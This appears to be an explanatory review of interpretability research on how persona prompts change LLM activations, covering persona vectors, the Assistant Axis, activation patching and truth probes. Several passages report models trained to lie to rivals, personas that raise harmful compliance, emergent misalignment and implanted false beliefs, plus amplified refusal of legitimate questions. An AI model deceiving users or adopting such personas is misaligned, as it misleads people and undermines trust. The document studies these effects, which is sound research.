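CKA doesn't identify which features change, as Usama and Chang acknowledge. Persona vectors are an attempt to do so for named traits. Chen, Arditi and others developed the method in *Persona Vectors* (2025), building on earlier work on steering, and *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) applies it to 53 traits. The researcher prompts the model to show a trait in one set of responses and not to show it in another, then subtracts the average activations:

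v = average of h(x) over responses with the trait − average of h(x) over responses without it

Here h(x) is the residual stream at one layer, averaged over all tokens of response x. The researcher projects another prompt's activations onto v to measure how strongly that prompt brings out the trait.

Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, used this method to warn people what their system prompts would do. For empathy, they wrote five pairs of system prompts, each with one prompt asking for compassion and one for detachment, and ran Llama-3.2-3B on 40 situations under every prompt. A second model rated the 400 responses from 0 to 100, and only those that showed the intended trait were used to compute the vector. Before the chatbot generated any text, the tool projected the activations at the last token of a user's system prompt onto this vector and 15 others. Users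 misjudged the scores for 11 of the 15 traits the researchers could analyze. Because the study compared users' judgments with these projections, it shows that people can't guess the model's activations, but not that they misjudge how their chatbots behave.

The pair of prompts behind each vector is the weak point in using it to separate content from wording. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) gives an example for the trait "evil". In the positive description, a character called Alex wants to cause harm and "speaks with a quiet malice". The negative description gives him a strong ethical compass but doesn't mention his voice. The difference between the two sets of responses could thus include a sinister way of talking as well as harmful intentions. A model prompted to talk like a pirate might then score too high on such a vector even when its medical advice is sound.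 Pairing the villain with an equally sinister-sounding character who means well would help to remove the effect of the voice.

### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) built similar vectors for whole characters. They wrote five system prompts for each of 275 roles, such as consultant, gamer, ghost and hive, and had three models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) answer 240 questions under each prompt. They discarded the responses in which the model didn't take on the role, then averaged the activations over the rest to get a vector for that role.

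Just 4 to 19 directions, depending on the model, accounted for 70 percent of the variance among the role vectors. In all three models, the main direction ran from fantastical or theatrical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to evaluators, reviewers and consultants. The default assistant lay close to the evaluator end. Lu and colleagues therefore defined an Assistant Axis as the default assistant's average activation minus the average role vector. For Qwen, the pirate was among the roles least like the assistant.

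Moving a model along this axis changed both the content and the wording of its replies. When a system prompt told Qwen to act as an economist, its replies normally still named Alibaba as its developer. When the researchers shifted its activations away from the assistant end of the axis, its replies gave São Paulo as its birthplace. A stronger shift often produced mystical, poetic prose.

A model's position along the axis also affects whether it complies with harmful requests. When Lu and colleagues paired such requests with system prompts for personas likely to comply, 65 to 89 percent of responses were harmful, compared with 0.5 to 4.5 percent without the system prompts. Shifting the activations toward the assistant lowered the rate. When Llama was prompted to play an eco-extremist and asked how to disrupt businesses that harm the environment, it suggested vandalism without the shift and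 boycotts with it.

They then tried a gentler intervention called activation capping, which acts only when a model strays too far:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

⟨h, v⟩ is the position of the activation h along the axis v, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If v has length one, τ is 5 and the activation is at 3, the formula adds 2v to bring it to 5. It leaves activations at 5 or above unchanged. Capping activations in 8 layers of Qwen or 16 of Llama cut harmful responses by nearly 60 percent without lowering performance on four benchmarks. The researchers seem to have chosen the best of many settings on those same tests, so the gain on new ones might be smaller.

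We can't infer a character's values from the model's position on the axis. In another experiment, Lu and colleagues gave Qwen a role and an unrelated question, then followed up with a harmful request. The further the first answer was from the assistant, the more often the second was harmful, but the correlation was moderate, at 0.39 to 0.52. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. A pirate could also be far from the assistant and still give the same advice as the assistant.

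Another complication is that the role vectors average activations over the model's own replies. A bard's reply contains different words from a consultant's, so some of the difference between their vectors must come from the text itself. When the researchers fed the chat version's replies to the version of Gemma without chat training, the main directions were nearly identical in the two versions. They infer that models acquire these directions in pre-training. That may be right, but the directions could also match because both versions processed the same words. Nadaf avoids this problem by running one fixed reply after two different persona prompts. Karny and colleagues avoid it when they score a system prompt before any reply exists, although their vectors still come from replies.

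### A janitor, a teacher, a robot and a dog

A sparse autoencoder doesn't require the researcher to choose traits in advance, as persona vectors do. It is a separate network trained to express each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Because only a few are active at once, each direction often corresponds to a feature a person can recognize, such as sarcasm or dogs. Many characters share some of these features. *The persona selection model* cites a study of features for sycophancy, secrecy and sarcasm that are active when a model processes text by people with those traits. Adding these features to the activations made the assistant show the same traits.

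*Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compares personas in Gemma 3 4B using autoencoders with about 65,000 features. The system prompt was "You are" followed by one of four characters: a janitor at a CD store, an English teacher, an assembly robot or a dog. The user's messages were emotionally charged everyday remarks. For comparison, the model also answered as itself and wrote stories about other characters. The researchers studied layers 9, 17 and 22 of the model's 34 layers and, after heavy filtering, kept 108, 225 and 196 features respectively. To find out what each feature did, they added it to or subtracted it from the activations and had another language model describe how the text changed.

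Two of the feature groups, tone and concept, roughly match the distinction between wording and content. Tone features make the text more formal, childlike or gritty, while concept features introduce a subject such as teaching, machinery or animals.

| | Layer 9 | Layer 17 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone features | 5 | 48 | 36 |
| Concept features | 2 | 24 | 42 |
| Features that all four personas share with the default assistant | 24 | 20 | 9 |

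The personas are thus much alike in the early layers and differ more in the middle and later ones, first mainly in tone and then more in subject matter. This is some evidence that a bare "You are" prompt changes more than style inside the model. But a feature for the concept of dogs makes a reply mention dogs, which is different from changing what it recommends. The filtering probably removed any features that would show a changed recommendation, because it dropped most features active in less than 40 percent of the samples, and a feature involved in one particular answer would rarely be active that often.

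Danilov and colleagues conclude that a persona keeps the core of the assistant and adds to it, while a character in a story lacks that core. A feature that makes the model comfort the user was active in at least 99.5 percent of samples for the assistant and for every persona, including a dog. This supports the view that prompts restyle one assistant rather than replace it. The contrast with stories is weaker evidence, because a persona is answering an upset user and a narrator is not. The researchers acknowledge that the assistant has no role in a story.

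The paper also reports two features that seem to switch the model between performing a character and commenting from outside. One was active in at least 97.5 percent of samples for the janitor, robot and dog, 45 percent for the teacher, and only 4.3 percent for the default assistant. Subtracting it simplified the character and brought back the assistant's usual way of speaking. With no persona, the same feature was active in 23 percent of samples where users expressed stress and 16 percent where they expressed anger, and the assistant sometimes became theatrical. A user's tone can apparently activate some of the same mechanisms as a persona prompt.

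### Empathy and the other 97 percent

A persona can change a trait in the output without moving the activations along that trait's direction. Ha, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial*, tested this with empathy in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. They divided empathy into three parts: acknowledging a person's feelings, interpreting the situation, and asking questions to learn more. For each part, they computed a direction from 100 online support forum replies that showed it and 100 that didn't. Adding a direction at layer 15 raised the matching score in all three models, so the directions give some control over empathy. However, they weren't independent, since pushing a model to ask more questions made it acknowledge feelings less.

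The researchers then had the models answer 200 support-seeking posts under prompts such as "You are a cynical person", with "You are a person" as the baseline. The cynical persona lowered Llama's score for acknowledging feelings by 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 2, but the personas hardly moved the activations along the corresponding direction. Averaged over ten personas, the three empathy directions together accounted for only 2.6 to 3.1 percent of the squared size of the change in activations.

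That share is small but not negligible. Llama's activations have 4,096 dimensions, so three random directions would capture about 0.07 percent of a change with no preferred direction. The empathy directions captured roughly 40 times as much. The figure may also be too low, because the directions came from the last token of other people's replies, while the persona effects were averaged over all the tokens of the model's own replies. The replies also differed in wording, which would add to the change whether or not the wording was related to empathy.

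Still, the result suggests that a persona prompt can change more than the trait it names. "You are a cynical person" names a single quality, but most of the change it made to activations at that layer was outside the directions that control empathy. Five directions accounted for 27 to 30 percent of the variance in this remainder, so it was not just noise. Ha and colleagues leave open whether those five directions encode style, associations with social groups or something else.

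## Experiments that alter the activations

The directions that Ha and colleagues could not identify may help to produce a persona's answers, or they may have no effect on later layers. Researchers have to change the activations and see whether the answer changes, because comparing activations can't show which is true.

Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, describe a difference in activations that normally has no effect on the model's answer. They gave Gemma 3 12B 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that were identical except for the applicant's name, which suggested a Black or a white applicant. The model showed no bias in its approvals, yet the average difference between the two groups' activations grew from layer to layer until just before the end. When the researchers multiplied this difference by up to 40 and added it to the activations in the middle layers,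 they could reverse nearly all of the decisions. The effect was strong in one direction, for example when they pushed white applicants' activations toward those of Black applicants, and much weaker in the other. A persona prompt could similarly change a model's activations without changing its answer.

A property can also be easy to read from activations without driving the answer. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts whether a statement is true from the activations of Gemma 2 9B. They split the probe into sparse autoencoder features and removed some of them while the model judged statements under an instruction to deceive. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's answer flipped up to 27 percent of answers. Removing the same number of features that mattered mainly to the probe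 flipped 6 percent, and removing random features flipped 1 percent. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) also reports the opposite case in image models that count objects. Replacing some middle-layer activations changed the count, although a probe could read little about the count from them.

### Activation patching

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, set out a procedure for patching that works as follows for two personas:

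1. Choose two prompts that differ in one respect and lead to different answers, such as "You are a good student" and "You are a bad student" before the same question.
2. Choose which activations to copy, such as the output of one feed-forward layer.
3. Run the model on the first prompt and save those activations.
4. Run it on the second prompt, but overwrite the chosen activations with the saved ones. Everything after that point computes as usual.
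5. Measure how far the output has moved toward the first prompt's answer.
6. Repeat for the other layers, positions or components of interest.

*PatchLens* (2026), which adapts the method for non-experts, uses the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". If inserting activations from the first run into the second makes the model continue with "Paris", those activations are enough to change the city the model names.

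The direction of copying affects what an experiment can find. Each attention layer contains several heads, which read from earlier tokens separately. Suppose two heads carry the word "good" forward, and either one is enough for the right answer. Copying bad-student activations into one head of the good-student run changes nothing, because the other still works. Copying good-student activations into either head of the bad-student run restores the answer. If the answer needs both heads, the results are reversed. Real models contain spare heads that become active when another is disrupted. In one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the spare heads made up for about 70 percent of the lost effect.

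Patching also reveals only the components that handle the difference between the two prompts. A component that responds to every "You are" line in the same way would not show up in a comparison of good-student and bad-student prompts.

### One word in the system prompt

Usama and Chang also used patching, but they measured how much of the output looked like code. In *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, Poonia and Jain (2025) measured the answer itself. Their system prompt was "You are a [word] student", with 16 words tested in the slot. Four were racial or national (such as Asian and British), four were colors (such as Black and Yellow), four were positive (good, intelligent, bright and sharp) and four were negative (bad, dull, stupid and dumb). The baseline was "You are a helpful assistant".

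The researchers tested Llama 3.2 1B on about 14,000 MMLU questions and repeated the main experiments on Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 1.5B. The prompt ended with "The best answer is", so the next token was the answer letter and they could read its probability directly. This removes sampling noise and most differences in wording.

Negative words lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 0.0027 compared with positive ones. The difference is statistically significant (p < 0.001) but very small, or about 38 correct answers in the whole exam. The effects of the racial and color words were less consistent.

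Many more answers changed than that average suggests. The table gives results for four of the ten prompt pairs the researchers compared in Llama 3.2 1B.

| Pair | Right only with the first | Right only with the second | Questions affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good student, bad student | 272 | 245 | 3.7% |
| Dumb student, bad student | 237 | 255 | 3.5% |
| Helpful assistant, Asian student | 262 | 227 | 3.5% |
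| Good student, sharp student | 71 | 72 | 1.0% |

Replacing "good" with "bad" reduced the number of correct answers by only 27 overall, which is not significant in McNemar's test (p ≈ 0.24). Swapping "dumb" and "bad" affected almost as many questions as swapping "good" and "bad", even though "dumb" and "bad" both describe a weak student. The particular word therefore seems to matter at least as much as the ability it implies. On many of these questions, the top answers probably had nearly equal probabilities, so a tiny change put a different letter first.

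For each pair of prompts, Poonia and Jain took the questions that the model got right only with the first prompt, and copied activations from the first prompt's run into the second's. They measured how much the correct letter's score rose relative to the average score of all four letters. In Llama 3.2 1B, the largest gains came from feed-forward layers 1 to 3 and attention layers 9 to 11. In the first feed-forward layer, copying the output at the persona word alone worked nearly as well as copying it at every position. The early feed-forward layers had no direct effect on the model's output, so their influence must have passed through later layers.

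The evidence fits the researchers' conclusion that early feed-forward layers add meaning to the persona word and that middle attention layers carry this information to the answer. Some early effect at the persona word was inevitable, since the two prompts differ only there. But the patch replaced only what the feed-forward layer had added and left the word's original vector in the residual stream, which suggests that the added information matters. The larger Llama gave similar results, while Qwen also showed strong effects in feed-forward layer 18 and the first attention layer.

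Another of their conclusions is weaker. Copying activations from the "helpful assistant" run into the "Asian student" run improved the answers, which they take as evidence that the affected components introduce a bias that lowers performance. However, they used only the 262 questions that the assistant got right and the student got wrong, so moving the model toward the assistant's answers was bound to help. The same patch would presumably have lowered performance on the 227 questions that only the student got right.

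### Twenty tokens and five movies

In the movie study by Yan and colleagues, the models had to list only the titles and years of five movies, so their answers contained almost nothing but content. Five exchanges preceded that request, each with one hint about race, gender or age, such as a Kwanzaa celebration or the slang "no cap". Matched conversations had neutral remarks in place of the hints. The researchers tested five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using 50 scenarios for each of nine groups.

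To find the layers responsible, they ran each model on both conversations, then ran the neutral one again with one layer's activations replaced by those from the conversation with hints. They changed only the last position, where the model predicts the first token of its reply. Apart from a small constant that keeps the ratio stable, each layer's score was:

score = 1 − JSD(patched, hinted) / JSD(neutral, hinted)

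Suppose the neutral and hinted distributions differ by 0.30 nats, and patching a layer reduces the difference to 0.06. The score is 1 − 0.06 / 0.30 = 0.8, so the patch removes 80 percent of the difference.

In the high-divergence cases the researchers inspected, 20 tokens out of vocabularies of 33,000 to 152,000 accounted for more than 90 percent of the JSD. These tokens were content words, the first pieces of titles associated with the group in the hints, and not function words such as "the". This is clear evidence of a content shift, but the format left little wording to change, so it doesn't show how changes in content and wording would compare in an ordinary reply.

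The correlation between activation differences and changed recommendations was highest, at 0.87, for hints that the user was Asian in Llama 3 8B, with the difference averaged over the ten highest-scoring layers. For hints that the user was Black, the correlation ranged from 0.49 to 0.82 across the five models when the researchers measured change by comparing plot summaries. Hints that the user was white caused no significant change in any model, and the correlations were at most 0.34.

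When a conversation hinted at two traits, the activation difference was roughly a weighted sum of the differences for each trait alone. The output can be less additive than the activations, though. In the three models the researchers checked, the recommendations changed by 28 to 38 percent less than the sum of the changes for each trait alone.

To test cause and effect, Yan and colleagues averaged the activation differences for one trait into a direction *v* of length one, and removed it while the model wrote its reply:

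h′ = h − α v(v·h)

With α = 1, the formula deletes the part of the activation *h* that lies along *v*. Larger values reverse its sign. If that part is 2, an α of 1 reduces it to 0 and an α of 5 changes it to −8.

In conversations with hints about race and age, exact deletion lowered the share of race-associated movies in Qwen3 8B's lists by 0.06, or about a third of a movie per list. Setting α to 4 lowered it by 0.13, while a prompt telling the model to ignore demographics lowered it by 0.05. Deleting a random direction with an equal-sized change did not lower the share. MMLU accuracy, a measure of general ability, fell only slightly, by at most 0.6 points at α = 1 and 2.8 points at α = 5.

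However, the method was unreliable. Even at the best strength for each case, the share of movies associated with the targeted trait fell significantly in only 7 of 18 settings. The largest drop, 0.17 for gender in Mistral 7B, required an α of 5. Exact deletion lowered the share by only 0.01, so almost all of the drop came from pushing the activations to the opposite side of neutral. For gender in Llama 3 8B, the edit did not lower the share, while the prompt lowered it by about 0.07.

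The hints came from the user, not a system prompt, and they also introduced new topics. A model might recommend a film about Black families because the user just mentioned Kwanzaa, even if it does not represent the user as Black.

### Heads that control style

A few attention heads may control much of a persona's manner. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) computed vectors for six personas (evil, sycophantic, hallucinating, humorous, passionate and a defeatist "loser") and measured how much each head contributed to each vector. In both Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the same three heads in a single layer stood out for all six personas. The researchers call them style modulation heads.

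In the main test, the researchers used system prompts to give Qwen2.5-7B a persona and set the outputs of the highest-contributing heads to zero, first in the main layer and then in two others. Persona scores fell sharply, but removing random heads had no such effect. MMLU accuracy and text coherence held steady, and instruction-following did too when the researchers removed only the heads in the main layer.

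Adding a persona at these heads also did less damage than adding it to the residual stream. Among settings that kept Qwen's text coherent, humor scores averaged 60.7 out of 100 with the three heads and 17.8 with the usual method, which adds a vector to the residual stream after a feed-forward layer.

This is good evidence that a model can lose much of a persona without losing what it knows, but it doesn't show that these heads control only wording. One prompt for the hallucinating persona tells the model to invent facts because "Specificity is more important than accuracy", and the sycophantic prompts tell it to agree with the user at the expense of the truth. A head that helps produce such answers affects their content. Stable MMLU scores show that the model can answer exam questions without the heads, but a persona could still change its answers through them. A more direct test would measure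 how many answers change under the humorous prompt, with and without the heads.

The idea that style is controlled separately also fits the harmful personas less well. When the researchers amplified these personas through the three heads, performance on MMLU and instruction-following sometimes fell more than when they changed the residual stream. Izawa and colleagues conclude that harmful responses are "not just stylistic artifacts". In two larger models, they found such heads spread over several layers.

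Features linked to role-play can also change answers. In *Improving LLM Reasoning through Interpretable Role-Playing Steering*, Wang, Shu and colleagues (2025) compared activations on 1,000 questions with and without a role, such as a math teacher or a quiz contestant. They selected the 15 sparse autoencoder features that the role increased most, then added them to the activations when the prompt contained no role. Accuracy rose in 25 of 27 comparisons across three models.

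The added features affected accuracy differently from the role prompt. On commonsense questions without worked examples, Llama 3.1 8B scored 31.9 percent normally, 27.3 percent with the role prompt and 39.8 percent with the features. On a set of math problems, Gemma 2 9B scored 37.5 percent normally, 75.3 percent with the role prompt and 45.1 percent with the features. Part of these gains may come from answer format, because adding four worked examples raised Llama's normal score on the commonsense questions from 31.9 to 72.2 percent.

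### Turning up the system prompt

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, change the scores that the activations produce instead of the activations themselves. At each step, their method, a form of contrastive decoding, runs the same model after the custom system prompt and after a default such as "You are a helpful assistant". With z for the two sets of token scores, the new distribution is:

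p = softmax(z_custom + α(z_custom − z_default))

A strength α of 0 leaves the custom prompt's effect unchanged, and higher values amplify it. To compute each token's weight, the ratio of its probability under the custom prompt to its probability under the default prompt is raised to the power α, then multiplied by its probability under the custom prompt.

In the earlier mushroom example, the default probabilities of "No", "Perhaps" and "Yes" were 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, and a persona changed them to 0.50, 0.20 and 0.30. At α = 1 the weights are 0.357, 0.200 and 0.900, which makes the probability of "Yes" 0.62. At α = 2 that probability rises to 0.86. Greedy decoding would print "No" under the ordinary persona and "Yes" at α = 1 or α = 2. The method can therefore reveal a content shift that was already in the scores but too small to change the printed answer.

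Dong and colleagues asked five models at temperature 0 to solve math problems as a student with high or low proficiency. The table gives accuracy in percent at strengths 0, 1 and 2.

| Model | Low-proficiency student | High-proficiency student |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 88.0, 46.5, 30.0 | 91.0, 89.5, 83.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 91.0, 31.5, 11.0 | 92.5, 90.0, 75.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 94.5, 44.5, 21.5 | 95.0, 96.5, 83.0 |
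| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.0, 12.5, 12.5 | 83.5, 75.5, 65.5 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 19.0, 13.0, 10.5 | 89.0, 88.0, 81.5 |

At ordinary strength, the Qwen models solved almost as many problems when playing a weak student as when playing a strong one. Llama and Olmo already did far worse in the weak role. The failure to imitate a less able person that Balog and Bakken observed therefore does not occur with every model and prompt.

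At strength 1, Qwen-2.5-14B lost 59.5 points when prompted as the weak student but only 2.5 as the strong one, so general damage from the method can't explain most of the weak student's drop. At strength 2, the strong student lost 17 points as well, so the method was then damaging ability in general. The weak-student prompt had hardly affected accuracy on its own, but it had evidently shifted the model's scores in a way that led to wrong answers once amplified. Some of that shift could have begun as wording, because a student who writes in short, simple sentences may skip steps and make mistakes. A prompt describing a student who writes simply but is good at math would have been a useful control.

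The strength setting changes wording and content together. When Dong and colleagues asked Qwen-2.5-14B to write like people of various ages, its text missed the target reading level by 3.4 school grades at strength 0 and by 1.8 at strength 2.

Refusals changed too. The researchers gave models a specialist role, such as medical assistant, and told them to refuse questions outside it. Llama-3.1-8B refused 18 percent of ordinary off-topic questions at strength 0 and 81 percent at strength 2, but the share of legitimate questions it accepted fell from 99 to 44 percent. The paper says that share was stable or rising, which its results contradict. The description does fit a variant that replaces the default prompt with one for an overly helpful assistant that answers everything. In that variant, Llama still accepted 97 percent of legitimate questions at strength 2 and refused 55 percent of the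 off-topic ones.

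## Whether a role-playing model represents the character's claims as true

The wrong math answers that Dong and colleagues obtained by amplifying a weak-student prompt don't show whether the model still represented the right ones. Similarly, a model playing Charles Darwin may state that light travels through the luminiferous aether, a substance that nineteenth-century physicists thought filled space, without representing the claim as true. Asking the model what it really thinks can't resolve this because, as *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs* points out, a model can base its response on anything in its input, so no prompt can guarantee an answer out of character. Researchers have therefore looked for representations of truth in models' activations.

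### How a truth probe works

A truth probe is a linear probe that separates true statements from false ones. The researcher runs the model on hundreds of labeled statements, such as "Paris is the capital city of France" and "Paris is the capital city of Germany", and saves the activation vector *h* at the last token of each. Logistic regression then finds weights *w* and a constant *b* for a score:

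s = w·h + b

The fit makes *s* positive for as many true statements and negative for as many false ones as possible. The researcher can then score statements outside the training set.

Raw scores have no natural unit, so researchers often calibrate them. With m for the average score of a set of known statements:

calibrated score = (s − m_false) / (m_true − m_false)

Typical false statements then score 0 and typical true ones score 1. If the two averages are −4 and 4, a raw score of −1.6 becomes 0.3, and a raw increase of 0.8 becomes a calibrated increase of only 0.1.

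These probes detect something that affects the model's output. According to *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025), changing activations along the truth direction nudges a model toward truthful completions. But the paper describes this "truth" as consistency with most of the training data, so a probe may be responding to how likely a statement is to appear in text, which usually correlates with whether it is true. *Not One Belief* (2026) adds that probes can generalize poorly from one dataset to another and may learn their training task instead of revealing what the model represents.

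A probe might also detect the answer the model is expected to give. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, demonstrated this with a game in which the system prompt gives the model a secret value, 0 or 1, which it should report truthfully to an ally and reverse for a rival. With an ally, the true value and the expected answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on games with allies could be detecting either one.

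Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B with rewards until it lied to rivals every time. A probe trained on both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on the model's activations with rivals, where 1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing and 0 is perfectly reversed, so the true value was still there. A probe trained only on allies scored 0.006 on the same activations. Anyone who treated it as a truth probe would have concluded that the model had lost or hidden the truth. However, the probe trained on both groups had about twice as many training examples. The true value was also written in the prompt, so that probe may have read a stored copy of the input.

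A prompt can also move the truth direction, since *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) finds that added context changes the direction's angle and size. A researcher can respond by training a new probe for each prompt, but the new probe can do worse than a fixed one. Jayabahu found that, under one system prompt, a newly trained probe scored 0.080 with rivals and an older, fixed one scored 0.986, although both were perfect with allies.

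### Darwin and the aether

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) chose historical characters because their errors are on record. They used 15 personas. Ten were real people, including Darwin, Marie Curie and Richard Nixon, and five were types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each persona, a language model wrote 120 statements of each of several kinds. Four of the kinds, with examples for Darwin, were:

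| | Darwin would have accepted it | Darwin would have rejected it |
|---|---|---|
| False today | The luminiferous aether transmits light | The Sun orbits the Earth |
| True today | Species evolve by natural selection | The continents drift |

The main comparison is between the two kinds of false statement, which cover similar topics. A probe that detects only present-day truth should score both kinds similarly, whatever the persona.

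The system prompts described each character's identity, era, manner of speaking and limits of knowledge. With these prompts, Llama 3.3 70B answered questions about its name, birthplace and occupation in character 100 percent of the time, and Qwen 3 8B did so 96.3 percent. The researchers then placed each statement in a user message after the system prompt and scored the activations at its last token, using a probe trained on the model without any persona. The table shows how far the system prompt moved the average raw score at layer 30 of Llama.

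| Kind of statement | Change in raw score |
|---|---|
| Simple facts true in any era | −2.38 |
| Blatant falsehoods | −1.99 |
| False, and the persona would have rejected it | −1.88 |
| Modern facts the persona could not have known | −1.73 |
| True, and the persona would have accepted it | −1.61 |
| False, but the persona would have accepted it | −0.91 |

Every score fell, and scores for simple truths fell furthest, so the drop can't mean that Llama had come to represent Victorian beliefs as true. Chat formatting and added text shift all the scores, so the researchers compare different kinds of statement. Scores for false claims the persona would believe fell by 0.97 less than scores for false claims it would reject. At layer 56 the gap was 0.86, and it was positive for all 15 personas.

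Falsehoods the persona would have accepted stayed on the false side, and the scores of truths it would have rejected did not fall significantly compared with those of truths it would have accepted. A model that had fully taken on Darwin's views would have scored the aether as true and continental drift as false, so Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that role-play of this kind is shallow. The small gap still needs an explanation, and likelihood is an obvious candidate, because a sentence about the aether is more natural after a prompt about Victorian England. Even without a persona, Llama's calibrated score for the accepted falsehoods was about 0.38, well above the 0 of an ordinary falsehood, perhaps because many of these claims once appeared in textbooks.

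The researchers acknowledge that their truth probe may track likelihood or coherence. They trained another probe to separate accepted falsehoods from rejected ones, and its direction was nearly at right angles to the truth direction, so the truth probe is not simply detecting what the persona would say. But this check doesn't measure likelihood. They could have measured it by computing each statement's probability under the prompt.

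The controls also suggest that part of the gap depends little on the particular character. In another condition, 32 questions and answers about the persona's life replaced the system prompt. The gap at layer 30 of Llama was 0.88 with the right person's biography, 0.67 with facts from other personas' lives, and about 0.35 with encyclopedia facts. In Qwen, however, only the right biography produced a positive gap. The published controls cover these question-and-answer examples, not the system prompts.

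The evidence from Qwen is weaker still for system prompts. At layer 24 the gap was 0.033, apparently on the calibrated scale, and it was positive for 9 of 15 personas. A fair coin would give at least 9 heads in 15 flips 30 percent of the time. *When Roleplaying, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), an anonymous release of the data, reports a gap of 2.07 at layer 20 of the same model, with all 15 personas positive. The two gaps seem to be in different units, but the number of positive personas doesn't depend on units, so the choice of layer or the scoring procedure evidently affects the result a good deal.

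### Prompting compared with training

Sturgeon and colleagues compared prompts with three kinds of training. In persona fine-tuning, the model learns from 300 question-and-answer pairs written in the character's voice. In character training, the model first learns to prefer replies that follow a short constitution, which describes the character's voice and worldview, over its own ordinary replies. It then trains on descriptions of itself written in character. The third kind trains the model on bad medical advice, which leads to emergent misalignment, or broad harmful behavior that appears after narrow training. This training doesn't involve a historical character, so the researchers tested claims such as denials of the Holocaust.

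They also tested behavior, with methods adapted from *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025), which measures the depth of a belief by whether it carries over to related questions, survives a challenge and resembles real knowledge in a probe. In the challenge test, they wrote a false claim into the model's own reply and followed it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In the reasoning test, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim.

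| Training | Probe shift, Llama | Probe shift, Qwen | Llama defended the claim | Llama reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | +0.05 | +0.04 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Character training | +0.124 | +0.089 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | +0.15 | 56% | 82% |

The probe shifts here are on the calibrated scale, so comparing them with the raw gap of 0.86 doesn't show that prompts have the largest effect. In the same raw units, persona fine-tuning had a larger gap of 0.93. The three rows also measure slightly different quantities. The figures for character training appear to be gaps between accepted and rejected falsehoods, while the other two rows give the rise in one set of false claims.

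The character-training result also depends heavily on the probe. At layer 56 of Llama, the gap was 0.20 with a probe trained on the new model, 0.04 with the original probe, and 0.39 with the original direction and a new calibration. All three are positive, so some shift toward the character's errors seems likely, but its size is very uncertain. The result for emergent misalignment is more robust, since using the original probe raised the shift for denials of historical atrocities from 0.29 to 0.48.

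More training doesn't explain the difference between persona fine-tuning and emergent misalignment, at least in Llama. The researchers trained one Llama model on 7,049 examples of Ada Lovelace's voice and another on the same number of examples of bad medical advice. The Lovelace model had a probe shift of 0.17 and defended its false claims 3.3 percent of the time, compared with 0.44 and 45.8 percent for the medical-advice model. In Qwen with 4,000 examples, however, the Lovelace model had the slightly larger probe shift.

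The results of the challenge test are hard to interpret. In one exchange, a fine-tuned model playing Darwin withdrew a claim about the aether, saying he was no physicist and should not have spoken with such certainty. Sturgeon and colleagues take such replies as a sign of weak commitment to the claim. But their prompt describes Darwin as modest and willing to acknowledge uncertainty, so backing down also fits the character. Emergently misaligned models present the opposite problem, because they defended false claims of every kind, including plain errors about geography. A general tendency to stand by any answer explains some of this, but not all, since the misaligned Llama defended ordinary truths less often than falsehoods.

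The model defended the persona's errors more often under more intensive methods of inducing the persona, and prompting was the least intensive. In the Voldemort experiments by Berczi and colleagues, by contrast, a short prompt changed identity and values at least as much as fine-tuning did. A prompt can also affect reasoning about facts if it includes them, but "You are Charles Darwin" includes no facts about light. In an example on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, researchers gave a Llama 70B model the false fact that cakes bake at 450°F, then asked it to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Prompted models used such facts in their reasoning, as did models trained on documents containing them.

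Training can also attach a false belief to a character without making the model act on it elsewhere. *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* describes a model trained on documents saying that Qwen3 believes chlorine gas is safe, although it is harmful. The model acted as if it held such beliefs when the system prompt named it as Qwen3, but not under other prompts. The experimenters used other assistant personas, such as Claude, as a control. The effect was smaller for beliefs that could harm the user. These experiments tested the model's answers, and *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* argues that current measures can't distinguish believing a claim from role-playing the belief.

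### Conversations that reversed the reading

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect. They wrote yes-or-no questions, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", and gave each one to Gemma 3 27B twice, once with "Yes" filled in as its reply and once with "No". The probe read the activations at that word, so they could score both answers, including the one the model would not have chosen.

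Their margin compares the two. With φ for the probe's score, a⁺ for the correct answer and a⁻ for the wrong one:

margin = Σ [φ(question, a⁺) − φ(question, a⁻)]

Suppose "No" is the correct answer to a question and scores 2, while "Yes" scores −1. The question then adds 3 to the margin. If a conversation changes the score for "No" to −1 and the score for "Yes" to 1.5, the question subtracts 2.5 instead. A negative total means the probe rates the wrong answers as more factual overall than the right ones.

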